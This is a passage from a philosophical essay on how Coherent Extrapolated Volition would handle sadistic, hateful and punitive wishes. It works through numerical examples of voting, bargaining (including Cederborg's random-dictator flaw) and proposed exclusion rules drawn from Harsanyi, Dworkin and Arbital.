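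In the worked example, the outcome changes if distance weakens a "no" as quickly as a "yes". The later Ivo's objection then has a push of only 1.2, and his present hatred easily outweighs it. Only the rule favouring a "no", which Yudkowsky had demoted, narrowly protected the neighbours. Without that rule, people with a strong and settled hatred could also help rewrite the procedure more easily, as could people with a strong and settled wish for peace.

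Arbital's version doesn't use the terms distance, spread and muddle, but it is still based on what people would "predictably" want, so unpredictable wishes presumably still count for less. It has no general discount for wishes that the present person would find hard to understand. Dropping that discount removes one advantage that present hatred had over extrapolated wishes, but it also removes one restraint on an AI that claims to know what people really want.

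### What the designer still has to choose

These rules apply to everyone's wishes without judging what the wishes are for, but they still favour some kinds of people. The muddle rule favours people who are certain of their wishes, and the distance rule favours people whose present wishes already resemble their later ones. A reluctant hater loses influence under both rules, because he doubts his hatred today and would reject it later. This is good for his victims, but a kind person who doubts his kindness loses influence in the same way.

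How much the misinformed hater's wish counts depends on how the AI handles his false belief. If it corrects the belief before weighing anything, his hatred may already be gone. If it weighs his present decision against what he would want after learning the truth, the hatred has the advantage of zero distance. The sadist's and the punisher's wishes keep their full weight either way, as long as both people are predictable and at peace with what they want.

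A designer who disliked Ivo's result could raise *r* for a "no" to 0.95, which would increase Ivo's later objection to 4.3. The reason might be neutral, such as evidence that people's long-term regrets are easier to predict than expected. If the only reason is that it protects the neighbours, the designer has made a moral judgement and put it into a number, where other people are less likely to notice it. No value of *r* would help with Marek. To reduce his push, the designer would have to count what his wish does to the neighbours.

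## Combining everyone's wishes and when hatred cancels or adds up

Nothing in Marek's own volition would protect his neighbours, but their volitions also count once the AI combines everyone's wishes. Marek's hatred had a push of 7.2 on the invented scale. A neighbour who objects with a strength of 10 to being hurt, and has no doubts, has a push of 10. One such neighbour therefore outweighs Marek, but three people like Marek outweigh two such neighbours by 21.6 to 20.

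### Strength as well as numbers

Yudkowsky says that coherence is not a simple majority vote, and that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might win against a weak, muddled one among 60%. For that to happen, each person in the minority has to count for more than six times as much as each person in the majority. For example, if 60 people in a hundred have a wish of strength 2 and muddle halves it, their wishes total 60. Ten people with a clear wish of strength 7 each would total 70 and win.

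A wish counts for more if people hold it with stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy. Victims usually have the stronger emotions, since people facing torture tend to oppose it more strongly than their enemies want it. Their philosophy may be less settled, though, because a terrified child has none and a fanatic may have a whole system. Opposition also counts for less if it is muddled. If someone's parents taught him that he deserves his beatings, his objection to being beaten may count for little unless the earlier clauses have cleared up his confusion.

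The AI also needs a common scale to add one person's wishes to another's, and Yudkowsky doesn't provide one. If it uses raw intensity, people who feel everything intensely get a larger say. If it gives everyone the same amount of influence to divide among their wishes, people who must use some of it to defend themselves against others' hatred have less left for their other wishes.

Because a "no" counts for more than a "yes", people who want the AI to hurt someone also need to win by a margin, though Yudkowsky doesn't say how large.

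### Why hatreds might cancel

Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect agreement even among people who hate one another. He writes that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King, he argues, love everyone, so their wishes add up like the photons in a laser. He compares love to particles that obey Bose-Einstein statistics, any number of which can share the same state, and hatred to particles that obey Fermi-Dirac statistics, no two of which can.

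The comparison is a little misleading, because two groups' hatreds don't contradict each other. An AI could satisfy both by making everyone suffer. The targets' desire not to be hurt counters each hatred, so the argument works only if the targets have enough influence.

Not all malicious wishes divide people in this way. A sadist in Belfast and a sadist in Karachi have nothing to disagree about if neither cares who suffers, so their wishes can add up as easily as Gandhi's and King's. People from rival religions who want to punish sinners disagree about who belongs in hell, but they could agree to build one and might agree on some of the people to put there. Loving wishes can also conflict. A Christian missionary and a Muslim missionary may both love everyone and therefore each want to convert everyone to their own faith.

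### A valley of 100 people

Imagine a valley with 40 Hill people, 40 River people and 20 Marsh people. For simplicity, suppose extrapolation has already done what it can, and everyone's remaining wishes are clear and predictable. The Hill people and the River people hate each other. Each person's wish for the other group to suffer has a strength of 5, and their objection to suffering themselves has a strength of 8.

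The Hill people's wish to hurt the River people totals 40 × 5, or 200, but the River people's objection totals 40 × 8, or 320, so the harm doesn't happen. The same calculation rules out harm to the Hill people.

If the hatred had a strength of 9, each group's wish to harm the other would win by 360 to 320, and the AI would harm both groups. People who love everyone can help prevent this. If each of the 20 Marsh people objects to both harms with a strength of 3, they add 60 to each group's defence, and both harms fail by 380 to 360. The Marsh people can object to both harms at full strength because protecting one group is compatible with protecting the other.

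At the original strengths, the people of the valley could even agree on peace. Under a rule against hurting anyone, each Hill person would gain 8 from his own safety and lose 5 from frustrated hatred, so he would be better off by 3, as would each River person. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest here because people who hate one another still have a reason to support the same rule.

Suppose that both large groups hate the Marsh people instead. The 80 haters have a combined strength of 400, while the Marsh people's objections add up to only 160. To stop the harm, each Marsh person would have to object with a strength of more than 20, four times the strength of each hater's wish. If the AI counts objections double, a strength of more than 10 is enough.

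The smaller the hated group, the harder this becomes.

| Share of people whom everyone else hates | How much more strongly each must object | If objections count double |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 4 times | Over 2 times |
| 10% | Over 9 times | Over 4.5 times |
| 1% | Over 99 times | Over 49.5 times |
| One person in 8 billion | About 8 billion times | About 4 billion times |

A victim of torture may well mind it more than 99 times as much as a typical hater wants it, so even a small minority could be safe from the worst harms if the AI measures raw intensity. The minority would be less safe from expulsion or public humiliation, which victims mind less and more people might enjoy. A single murderer, who is an obvious target for the punisher, would have almost no chance of outweighing billions of people who wanted the same punishment as the punisher did.

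Sympathisers make a large difference because each one leaves the haters' side and joins the victims'. If 10 of the 80 change sides and object as strongly as the Marsh people do, 70 haters face 30 objectors, and each objector's wish needs to be only a little over 2.3 times as strong as a hater's.

The result also changes if the AI gives everyone an equal budget. Suppose each person has 10 points to divide among all their wishes, and each of the 80 haters spends 2 on hurting the Marsh people. The Marsh people can prevent the harm only by spending more than 8 points each. That leaves each of them less than 2 points for influencing the rest of the future, while each hater still has 8.

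Arbital defends this kind of sacrifice in the case of animals, arguing that if most people don't care about animals and a minority does, the minority can reasonably give up some of its influence to protect them. That seems fair enough for people pursuing something they value, but much less fair for the Marsh people, who have to give up influence because other people want to hurt them.

### Victims without a vote

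Yudkowsky's most serious worry in 2004 involved victims who, unlike the Marsh people, could not object on their own behalf. He asked what would happen if only 20% of people were nice, cared about niceness or would become nice when extrapolated. The selfish majority wouldn't vote to send themselves to hell, but they might vote to let anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating and torturing innocent minds.

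That rule would harm none of the people voting on it, so only those who cared about the created minds would object. In the valley, 20 sympathisers would face 80 people who wanted the rule, and each sympathiser would again have to object more than four times as strongly as each supporter wanted it. But they would be objecting on behalf of strangers who didn't yet exist, and few people feel as strongly about strangers as about their own safety. The victims' wish for the torture to stop wouldn't count, so a trillion victims would have no more influence than one, unless the larger number made the sympathisers object more strongly.

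The 80 wouldn't all need to be malicious either. Perhaps only one of them would torture anyone, and the other 79 would just want to use their computers without interference. The sadist could then get his wish because the others wanted a freedom that also allowed torture.

Yudkowsky writes as if the selfish 80% would win the vote. But if strong feelings among 10% can defeat weak ones among 60%, then 20% who care strongly might defeat 80% who hardly care. Arbital applies this more hopeful reasoning to animals. Once a superintelligence could meet people's needs in other ways, most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals, so even a small, strongly opposed minority should be able to prevent it.

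That hope fails in Arbital's "selfish bastards" scenario. After any reasonable extrapolation, 90% of people would still favour a world in which they had rights but could create artificial people and hurt them. They would enjoy being "God-Emperors" so much that their wishes outweighed even strong objections from the other 10%. By the arithmetic used for the valley, each objector would have to care more than nine times as much as each would-be emperor to outweigh them. Arbital's answer is to rerun the extrapolation without people's callous parts, which suggests that adding up wishes doesn't solve the problem by itself.

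Victims could also be given votes, but Arbital restricts the vote to human beings alive today, on the grounds that this is a simple boundary people can agree on and that voters who care about other beings can be expected to protect them. Votes for created minds would also be easy to abuse, since a sadist could create a trillion minds that agreed with him. And victims aren't necessarily kind. According to Arbital, if animals had votes, their extrapolated wishes might favour a world in which they ruled over other suffering animals.

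Giving each person a separate world to run wouldn't protect created minds either, because a sadist could fill his own world with victims. Yudkowsky objects to starting with separate worlds for a different reason. He thinks people could move from a collective system to an individual one but not back, so any mistake about how separate worlds should interact would be permanent.

A selfish majority could also make its victory permanent. Yudkowsky suggests the 80% might rewrite the initial dynamic to include only themselves. The other 20% would then have no vote in the next round, however strongly they objected.

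One questioner, Christian Rovner, was uncomfortable that the design didn't rule this out. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could learn that a right was inalienable only by asking the people who believed in it, and if most extrapolated people didn't believe in it, the majority might win. He saw no way to prevent this without the programmers in effect taking over the world.

### A hateful "no"

Counting objections double helped the Marsh people when their enemies wanted the AI to hurt them, but it works against them if their enemies ask the AI not to help them.

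Suppose a disease is spreading, and the Hill and River people say "don't give the Marsh people medicine". This is an objection, so their combined strength of 400 counts as 800. The Marsh people's request for medicine is a "yes" and gets no bonus, so each of them would need a strength of more than 40 to win, which is eight times the strength of each hater's wish. When the Hill and River people wanted to hurt them directly, each Marsh person needed only a little over twice a hater's strength.

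Mutual hatred no longer cancels either. If the Hill people object to medicine for the River people with a strength of 5 each, their total of 200 counts as 400 and outweighs the River people's 320. The River people can block the Hill people's medicine in the same way. Neither group then gets treated, even though both care more about their own health than about hurting each other.

They could escape this by agreeing to a single package that gave everyone medicine, since each person would value his own treatment at 8 and dislike the other group's at only 5. So the designer has to decide whether the AI should look for such packages or consider each request separately. Looking for packages wouldn't save the Marsh people if the two large groups could agree on one that treated only their own members.

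A designer could try to prevent hateful vetoes by letting people object only to things that affect their own lives. That would stop the Hill people from blocking the River people's medicine, but it would also stop sympathisers from objecting to the torture of artificial minds. To allow the second objection but not the first, the designer would need a rule about which preferences about others' lives count.

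### From voting to bargaining

Arbital suggests a different way to protect minorities, borrowed from work on moral uncertainty. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, asked how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is right. He imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Someone who gave moral egoism a 90% chance and utilitarianism a 10% chance would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of their income to a cause that is especially important under utilitarianism.

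Under ordinary majority rule, the egoist delegates could ignore the utilitarians. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the vote were a lottery in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. In reality, the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this. The imaginary lottery gives them a reason to bargain even with small groups.

Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out the idea in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They illustrate it with Kira, who is unsure about the ethics of eating meat. The largest bloc in her parliament, with 40 of 100 delegates, favours pork pie because Kira would enjoy it most. All the others strongly oppose pork, and some also object to clams. After bargaining, the parliament would probably choose lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none strongly oppose.

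In the version for CEV, the delegates represent extrapolated people instead of moral theories. At first this seems better for the Marsh people than simple majority rule, under which the other 80 could do anything to them. With the lottery, all the delegates believe that the Marsh delegates have a 20% chance of deciding the outcome, so the Hill and River delegates have a reason to offer them something. If the Hill and River people's hatred is fairly mild, the Marsh people might secure their safety by giving up most of their share of the future.

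Newberry and Ord also think the parliament resists fanaticism, because a moral theory can't gain power by treating every issue as enormously important. Each theory has a fixed number of delegates, who have to choose where to use their influence. Newberry and Ord expect delegates to make concessions to keep options they would badly want to avoid out of the lottery. This encourages compromise between moral theories, but if the delegates represent people who want others to suffer, it gives the cruelest delegates the most bargaining power.

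### How 1% could take everything

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagined a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely want the AI to punish all heretics as severely as possible, and aren't just threatening this to get something else. Cederborg also assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so the problem doesn't come from mistakes in extrapolation.

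Yudkowsky later restated the objection with simple numbers. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else. For each of the others, heaven is worth +1, hell is worth −100, and a future that contains nothing for them is worth 0. If the delegates don't reach a deal, they expect the AI to pick one delegate at random and do whatever that delegate wants, which is called the random-dictator baseline.

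Assume that the other 99% all want heaven for everyone. Without a deal, they have a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell:

*0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01*

That is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 99% would be better off giving the whole future to the 1% in return for not being tortured. If the 1% prefer the whole future to a small chance of creating hell, they would accept, and all the delegates would vote for the deal.

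The outcome depends on how many people want hell for others and how bad it would be.

| Share who want hell for others | Value of hell to each victim | Value of the lottery to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −10 | 0.89 |
| 1% | −100 | −0.01 |
| 1% | −1,000 | −9.01 |
| 10% | −100 | −9.1 |
| 0.01% | −10,000 | −0.0001 |

The last row shows that one person in 10,000 could be enough if the hell was terrible enough. A far larger share of people consistently endorsed creating a hell in the survey on fanaticism, though nobody knows how many of them would still want it after extrapolation.

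When the lottery is worth −9, the others would rather accept a fairly severe punishment than face the lottery. This could allow a deal with fanatics who care only about punishing heretics and place no value on an empty future. The fanatics could give up a small chance of the maximum punishment in exchange for a certain but lesser one. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates a million billion minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments those minds for a million billion subjective years. The heretics' delegates would agree to this if the AI could devise something far worse.

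The more harm a person wants to do, the more the others will concede to avoid it. Newberry and Ord are right that a delegate gains nothing just by caring intensely about an outcome, but the fanatics gain power because everyone else cares intensely about avoiding what the fanatics want.

Putting everyone's wishes on the same scale before the bargaining began wouldn't help. The result depends on whether an ordinary person would rather have nothing than take a 1% risk of hell for a 99% chance of heaven, and rescaling doesn't change that preference.

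A reviewer of Cederborg's post pointed out that the problem could arise without astronomical torture, among five people with some cake, one of whom is a sadist who likes spanking. Suppose cake for everyone is worth +1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −5. If the sadist has a one-in-five chance of deciding what happens, the lottery is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 to each of them, so they would let him eat all the cake to avoid it.

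The threat poses no real danger, because the AI never holds the lottery. If the 1% voted for hell and everyone else voted for heaven, heaven would win. The others give up the future only because their delegates falsely believe a vote for hell might succeed.

The failure would also be hard for the AI to detect. In the 2004 design, the AI stops when people's wishes are too chaotic to read. Here it would find almost unanimous agreement on a future in which 99% of people got nothing or suffered, so that safeguard would not be triggered. To catch the failure, someone would have to examine the outcome itself or find the flaw in the rules beforehand.

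In the 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed that Cederborg's argument was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. According to Cederborg, the Arbital entry dates from 2016, so the flaw had been in the published proposal for about seven years. Yudkowsky didn't say in the note what should replace the baseline.

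### What could replace the lottery

If the designer removes the imaginary lottery and keeps the vote, a small group of fanatics loses its power, but minorities lose their protection too. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a January 2025 post by Cederborg, considers Condorcet rules, which choose the option that would beat every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. If 51% of people want to harm the other 49%, harming them wins the vote and the AI does it.

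Strength of feeling makes no difference under the Condorcet rule. If 51 people in a hundred want to harm the other 49, the victims lose even if they object a thousand times as strongly as their enemies want the harm. If the AI added up strengths instead, the victims would prevail if each objected only about 4% more strongly than each enemy wanted the harm.

Sometimes no option wins, as in the Condorcet paradox that Newberry and Ord describe, where a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Suppose everyone in the valley would rather see any other group suffer than have peace, but would choose peace over suffering themselves. The Hill people most want to hurt the River people, the River people most want to hurt the Marsh people, and the Marsh people most want to hurt the Hill people.

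In one-to-one votes, hurting the River people beats hurting the Marsh people by 60 to 40, hurting the Marsh people beats hurting the Hill people by 80 to 20, and hurting the Hill people beats hurting the River people by 60 to 40. Peace loses to all three of these options. The AI would need another rule to break the cycle, and if that rule covered only the three options in the cycle, the AI would have to choose someone to hurt.

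Another possibility is to allow only deals that leave nobody worse off than they would be in a world without the AI. Fanatics could then no longer use a chance of AI-made hell as a bargaining position, but they could still demand a great deal. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic are sharing 20 cakes, and the fanatic dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as he likes each cake he gets himself. If every heretic gets one cake, the fanatic needs nine to break even.

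A stricter fanatic might think an AI that spared heretics was worse than no AI, however much cake he got. He would reject any plan that let the heretics go free, and they would reject any plan that punished them, so the AI could do nothing for anyone. Cederborg thinks there would always be someone like this among billions of people. Extrapolation might change many fanatics' minds, but this rule would still fail if even one of them kept his view and could not be satisfied.

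The 2004 method of adding up strengths handles a tiny cruel minority much better than the parliament does. If one person in a hundred wants hell for everyone else, his wish faces the objections of 99 people who have a great deal to lose. He could win only if the AI let a single wish have almost unlimited strength. A cap on strength would prevent that, but it would also limit how strongly a hated minority could object to torture. With a cap of 10, the Marsh people could not reach the strength of more than 20 that they needed to stop the other 80.

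### Who gets counted

When everyone's wishes are combined, the misinformed hater's wish, if it survives the earlier steps, will probably fail against a large group that can object. The reluctant hater has little influence because his wish is muddled. The punisher does best when he wants to punish people whom almost everyone else also condemns. The sadist does best with artificial victims, or in a parliament where other people will offer him concessions not to hurt them.

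A commenter on the Arbital entry doubted that an equal vote for every living person was the obvious choice. The commenter suggested that rich people might want votes in proportion to current influence, traditional people might want to include the dead, and parents might want to include future generations. Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004 that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Who gets a vote matters for malice because anyone the designer leaves out has no vote against a sadist's wish to hurt them.

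None of these methods checks wishes for malice, and none is neutral, because each gives some people an advantage. Capping the strength of wishes favours large groups, giving extra weight to objections favours people who can phrase their wishes as refusals, and the lottery favours people whose wishes terrify others.

A designer can reject the random-dictator baseline without giving up neutrality. The baseline lets a person who wants to torture others obtain more of the future than an equally determined person who wants to plant gardens, which is unequal treatment whether or not torture is wrong. The case of the 80 haters and the 20 Marsh people is harder because the AI can count everyone equally and still hurt the Marsh people. A designer who wants to protect them regardless of the totals has to decide that some wishes shouldn't count.

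## Adding an explicit exclusion and what it costs in neutrality

A rule that malicious wishes don't count would immediately protect the Marsh people. It would reduce the 80 haters' combined strength from 400 to zero, leaving the Marsh people's objections, which total 160, unopposed. Yudkowsky refused to put such a rule into the initial dynamic, although he hoped humanity would later adopt something like it.

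### The advice you would give your enemies

Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky proposes asking everyone for general advice and deleting each adviser's name before reading it. Dennis then has to recommend a policy that would be just as good if somebody else were in his place.

The al-Qaeda programmers are harder to answer, because they sincerely fear that their own mistake will ruin the future of Islam. One of them asks what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was also building a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. They need advice that could save him from errors he can't see, and he is most likely to accept it if he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell the American to extrapolate his own wishes and to include the whole world,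 since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims, and Yudkowsky takes the same advice himself.

Yudkowsky argues that he can't write his own idea of kindness into the AI, because he wouldn't want al-Qaeda programmers to write in theirs. For the same reason, he says that programmers who define kindness for everyone take over the world "by proxy". He also distrusts his own judgement. If he wrote down ten inalienable rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong, and each extra rule might forbid something that made more sense than he realised.

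Another reason is that he wants to leave people with nothing to fight over. Arbital compares people who disagree to two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his own estimate into an AI, but both could accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence. People who disagree about hell might likewise accept the same procedure, as long as nobody knows the result.

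A reader of the Arbital entry doubted that giving everyone an equal vote would prevent a fight, because it takes much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators. The Marsh people would have an even better reason to resist. If they expect to lose by 400 to 160, they have reason to fight over a procedure without an exclusion, just as their enemies have reason to fight over one that includes it.

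Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda test may also permit a rule against sadism, though probably not one against the punisher. The al-Qaeda programmers would fear an American AI that counted Americans' hatred of Muslims, so they might well advise its builder to ignore anyone's wish to hurt people for fun or out of hatred. The builder would gladly give them the same advice. The two sides would disagree about the punisher, because the programmers may believe that God wants unbelievers to suffer and wouldn't call that malice.

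Yudkowsky writes that he would decline to help with certain things even if people's coherent volitions included them, and that he thinks it "proper for a CEV to say the same", though he calls this only one person's opinion. It is hard to see how a CEV could do that. An AI that refuses because the extrapolated people would want it to is just following the ordinary procedure. For it to refuse regardless of what they want, somebody must have added the kind of rule that Yudkowsky declined to write.

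Yudkowsky has a clearer answer for the programmers: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may refuse to run a CEV that has gone wrong, just as he may refuse to murder Steve for Fred, and humanity will be no worse off than before, but they may not adjust a running CEV until they like the result.

### Why Harsanyi left out malice

Harsanyi counted only informed and carefully reasoned preferences, much as the first two clauses do. He still thought he needed a separate rule to exclude "antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" (Chang, 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*).

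Harsanyi was a utilitarian who wanted society to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible on average. He thought the reason to care about people's preferences is goodwill towards them. Goodwill towards Marek is a reason to help him get clean water, but no amount of it obliges anyone to help him hurt his neighbours out of malice. On this view, Marek remains a member of the moral community, but society need not consider preferences that come from the hostile part of his personality.

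Harsanyi's argument seems to apply to CEV, because Yudkowsky says he intends to help people. Yudkowsky's test of whether killing Steve would help Fred left out Steve's interests. Harsanyi's argument includes them, since someone with goodwill towards both men wouldn't help either of them hurt the other. Yudkowsky could reply that CEV is meant to find out what humanity wants, and that an AI that leaves out the unpleasant part of the answer is no longer doing that.

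The philosopher Robert Goodin generalised Harsanyi's approach. His *Laundering preferences* (1995) contrasts a starving person's satisfaction at being fed with a sadist's satisfaction at being indulged. Many people conclude that we need rights to protect us from wishes like the sadist's. Goodin thinks they give up too early, because society could clean, or "launder", preferences before adding them together. He thinks we hesitate to do this only because we know too little about why people have the preferences they do. An AI that could read Fred's mind and see that he wants Steve dead out of hatred would have much less reason to hesitate.

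Goodin justifies the laundering by arguing that a society's choice to respect people's preferences already limits which preferences it can count. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argues that a method that gives everyone's preferences equal weight can't be neutral about a Nazi's wish that Jews have fewer of their preferences fulfilled because they are Jews.

Critics answered that the exclusion itself violates equality. H. L. A. Hart thought ignoring someone's preferences about other people gives that person less than equal weight. Chang, who favours exclusion, also finds no strict contradiction in believing the Nazi is wrong and counting his wish anyway. But a society that did so would sacrifice some people's interests to a view it considered false, simply because the view was popular.

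Hare thought that utilitarians could do without the rule, since no actual Nazis wanted to be rid of the Jews strongly enough to outweigh the suffering this caused. Chang replies that one can always imagine more Nazis and fewer Jews. For the same reason, Chang thinks it isn't enough to discount hateful preferences. If the AI gave them a tenth of their normal weight, the 20 Marsh people would be safe from their 80 neighbours. But if everyone else hated a group that made up 1% of the population, to be safe its members would still have to object almost ten times as strongly as each hater wanted the harm.

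Harsanyi's list is also hard to apply to the punisher, because it excludes preferences by their motive and the punisher says his motive is justice. Harsanyi knew that he lacked a general test. The earlier philosopher Leonard Nelson had divided interests into legitimate and illegitimate without a clear formal criterion, and Harsanyi left the problem of finding one for another occasion.

He later accepted a much broader rule from Dworkin, which excludes every *external preference*, a preference about what other people should get. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant may want a law school to exclude black students because that improves his own chances, or because he despises them. The rule counts the self-interested preference in full and excludes the one based on contempt.

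Dworkin's rule would exclude the punisher's wish whatever his motive, but it would also exclude a mother's wish for her children to do well and anyone's wish that artificial minds not be tortured. Dworkin thinks that counting such wishes is unfair because it gives people whom many others love more than their share. But artificial minds have no vote of their own, so under the rule no one's wishes on their behalf would count.

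### Comparing the options

Yudkowsky and others have considered several ways to stop malice. They differ in how much they remove and in who makes the judgement.

| Option | What it removes | Who decides | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolate compassion but not hatred | Hateful feelings | The designer | Victims may lose the anger behind their objections |
| Weight people by kindness | Part of an unkind person's say on everything | Whoever defines kindness | A large enough group of haters still wins |
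| Last Judge | The whole outcome or nothing | One chosen person | A good future may horrify the judge |
| At most three tries | Up to two unwelcome results | The programmers | They may accept a result whose flaws they can't see |
| Contributor vote with a fallback | The parts of people that would disregard everyone else if unchecked | The project's contributors, after extrapolation | A punisher who cares about some people may pass |
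| Consent rule | Hostile wishes about a person who doesn't approve of them | Each person, about wishes that concern them | Victims created later have no protection |

Excluding hatred would remove more than malice. A woman's hatred of the man who beat her may strengthen her objection to the beatings, and John Brown's hatred of slavery would be excluded along with Breivik's hatred of Muslims. Compassion can also make people want revenge. Ivo, for example, might want to punish the neighbours because he pities the children who drank from the wells.

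Weighting people by kindness wouldn't necessarily save the Marsh people. If the AI gave each hater's wishes half weight, the haters would still win by 200 to 160. It would have to reduce their weight below 0.4 to protect the Marsh people, and that would also discount the haters' wishes for food and medicine. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes the idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement", though he accepts that the extrapolated population might choose it.

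### One judge and three tries

The Last Judge is a person, chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, who looks at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts and answers only yes or no. In Arbital's version, the judge is a volunteer who might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers can't learn what the judge saw and use it to adjust the AI.

A Last Judge would probably notice a future full of torture chambers, but might also reject a good future, just as an abolitionist from 1800 might have rejected one with interracial marriages. Yudkowsky would advise al-Qaeda programmers to set up many safeguards around their Last Judge, because he wouldn't want them to find out that everyone ends up an atheist. Even a well-meaning modern judge would face difficult cases. In one case Yudkowsky describes, the AI lets infants develop into strange minds of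 their own while their bereft parents weep, and the judge has to weigh the parents' grief against sophisticated arguments that this is right. Yudkowsky doubts he would answer ten such questions correctly.

The judge also can't remove one cruelty and keep everything else. If the universe flourished while one man tormented Bob on the old Earth, the judge would have to accept that or reject the whole future.

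The programmers might want to try again if the judge says no or they otherwise find that CEV has failed. Yudkowsky would allow at least three attempts but wouldn't want many more. He describes choosing among three results as about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). Choosing among sixteen would be 4 bits, and he thinks programmers should be extremely reluctant to go that far.

The number of attempts matters. If each plausible way of extrapolating people independently has a 20% chance of removing the haters' wish, the chance that at least one of three attempts removes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. With sixteen attempts, it is 97%. Programmers who tried that many times would almost certainly get the result they wanted, but they would learn very little from it about what humanity wants. Arbital adds that after a dozen tries, the answer they accepted would probably be the first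 one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

Even if programmers are limited to three tries, they can still put much of their own morality into each one. Yudkowsky's suggestions for later attempts include extrapolating an idealised human with "an initial push toward altruism", or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. Both favour kindness, much as the option of leaving out hatred does.

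### The contributors' vote

Arbital's safeguard is meant to avoid giving that choice to the programmers as they are today. It addresses the fear that a large majority would want to own and hurt artificial people.

1. The AI extrapolates everyone's wishes and works out the result, as though nobody were going to check it.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and asks them to vote yes or no on that result. If they say yes, the AI acts on it.
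3. If they say no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that would act without regard for anyone else if they had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote on this fallback result. If they reject that too, the AI shuts down.

The contributors vote on whether the result is too horrible to allow. Before each vote, the AI removes their strategic reasons for holding out for a better alternative. Otherwise they might reject a decent result because they expected to like the fallback more.

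The procedure can end in only three ways, so the contributors have at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same limit as for programmers with three tries. Al-Qaeda contributors could reject a godless future, but they couldn't replace it with an Islamic one of their own design. Their veto would still be a privilege, since the billions of people who contributed nothing don't have one.

The fallback screens out selfish people more effectively than punishers. A would-be emperor who cares for nobody else would lose the part of himself that wants to rule over slaves, even though he may have no malice. The punisher, however, may care deeply about his family and the righteous. Arbital's text discards decision processes that, given power, "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". Read literally, this spares a punisher who would find out what believers want and look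 after them, even if he also built a hell for everyone else. On a very literal reading, even the sadist might be spared, because he would take great interest in what his victims want in order to deny it to them.

The designer could require concern for every person instead of just some people. The punisher would then lose his wish to send sinners to hell but keep his love for his family. He would complain, with some justification, that the designer had settled a religious question against him.

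### Is it poetic justice?

Arbital defends the fallback by arguing that objections to it are self-defeating. If it is acceptable to act unilaterally, the contributors may unilaterally discard the parts of people that would do so. Suppose Alice would disregard everyone else if she had power, but demands that the contributors be altruistic enough to include that part of her. Arbital replies that they will try to include it, but that she has no grounds for complaint if this turns out badly and they use the fallback.

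This argument works well against people who claim that the powerful may do as they like. But it doesn't contradict a sadist who merely wants to hurt people and makes no claim about what anyone may do, though it also leaves him with no moral complaint to make.

The punisher has a better reply, because he thinks sinners deserve to suffer and a righteous person may make sure they do. He doesn't think just anyone may use power however they like, so he can say without contradicting himself that the contributors are wrong to prevent that suffering. To answer him, they would have to argue that nobody deserves endless suffering, which is the moral argument the appeal to poetic justice was meant to avoid.

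Showing that Alice is a hypocrite also doesn't refute a kind person who objects on her behalf. A libertarian who would never hurt anyone might think that every person should have a vote that reflects their whole character, including the ugly parts.

Arbital has a stronger argument for the final step, in which the AI shuts down. If the contributors would regret having built the AI, fairness doesn't oblige them to run it. That justifies refusing to help, but not removing part of Alice's volition and then acting in everyone's name.

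### Wishes about Steve

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes giving each person the AI extrapolates control over wishes that refer to them. For example, a wish about Steve would count only if it was concern for his well-being or if he approved of counting it. Cederborg argues that Steve otherwise has almost no influence over which wishes about him the AI adopts, because billions of other people outvote him.

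This rule protects the Marsh people however many enemies they have. It also solves the bargaining problem, since delegates can't threaten to vote for hell if the AI won't count that wish. The AI doesn't need to decide whether someone is a sadist, a hater or a sincere believer in justice, because it only asks Steve what he accepts.

A punisher who wants Steve in hell forever usually thinks Steve deserves it, not that it will do Steve good. His wish therefore fails the first condition, and Steve would almost certainly not approve of it. But if the punisher believed that a thousand years of pain would purify Steve's soul, he could call his wish concern for Steve's well-being. To exclude it, the designer would have to define well-being, or at least say that religious purification doesn't count. A guilty man might also approve of his own punishment because he believed he deserved it, and then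 the AI would count the wish to punish him.

The designer must also decide which wishes are about Steve. A wish to keep him away from a child may be about Steve, the child or both. A superintelligence could probably keep the child safe without hurting Steve, so it could count the wish for safety and ignore the rest. A harder case is someone who wants "a valley without Marsh people" and insists that this is about the valley. Accepting that description would leave the rule protecting almost nobody, but treating every wish that affects other people as a wish about them would let each person block much of ordinary life.

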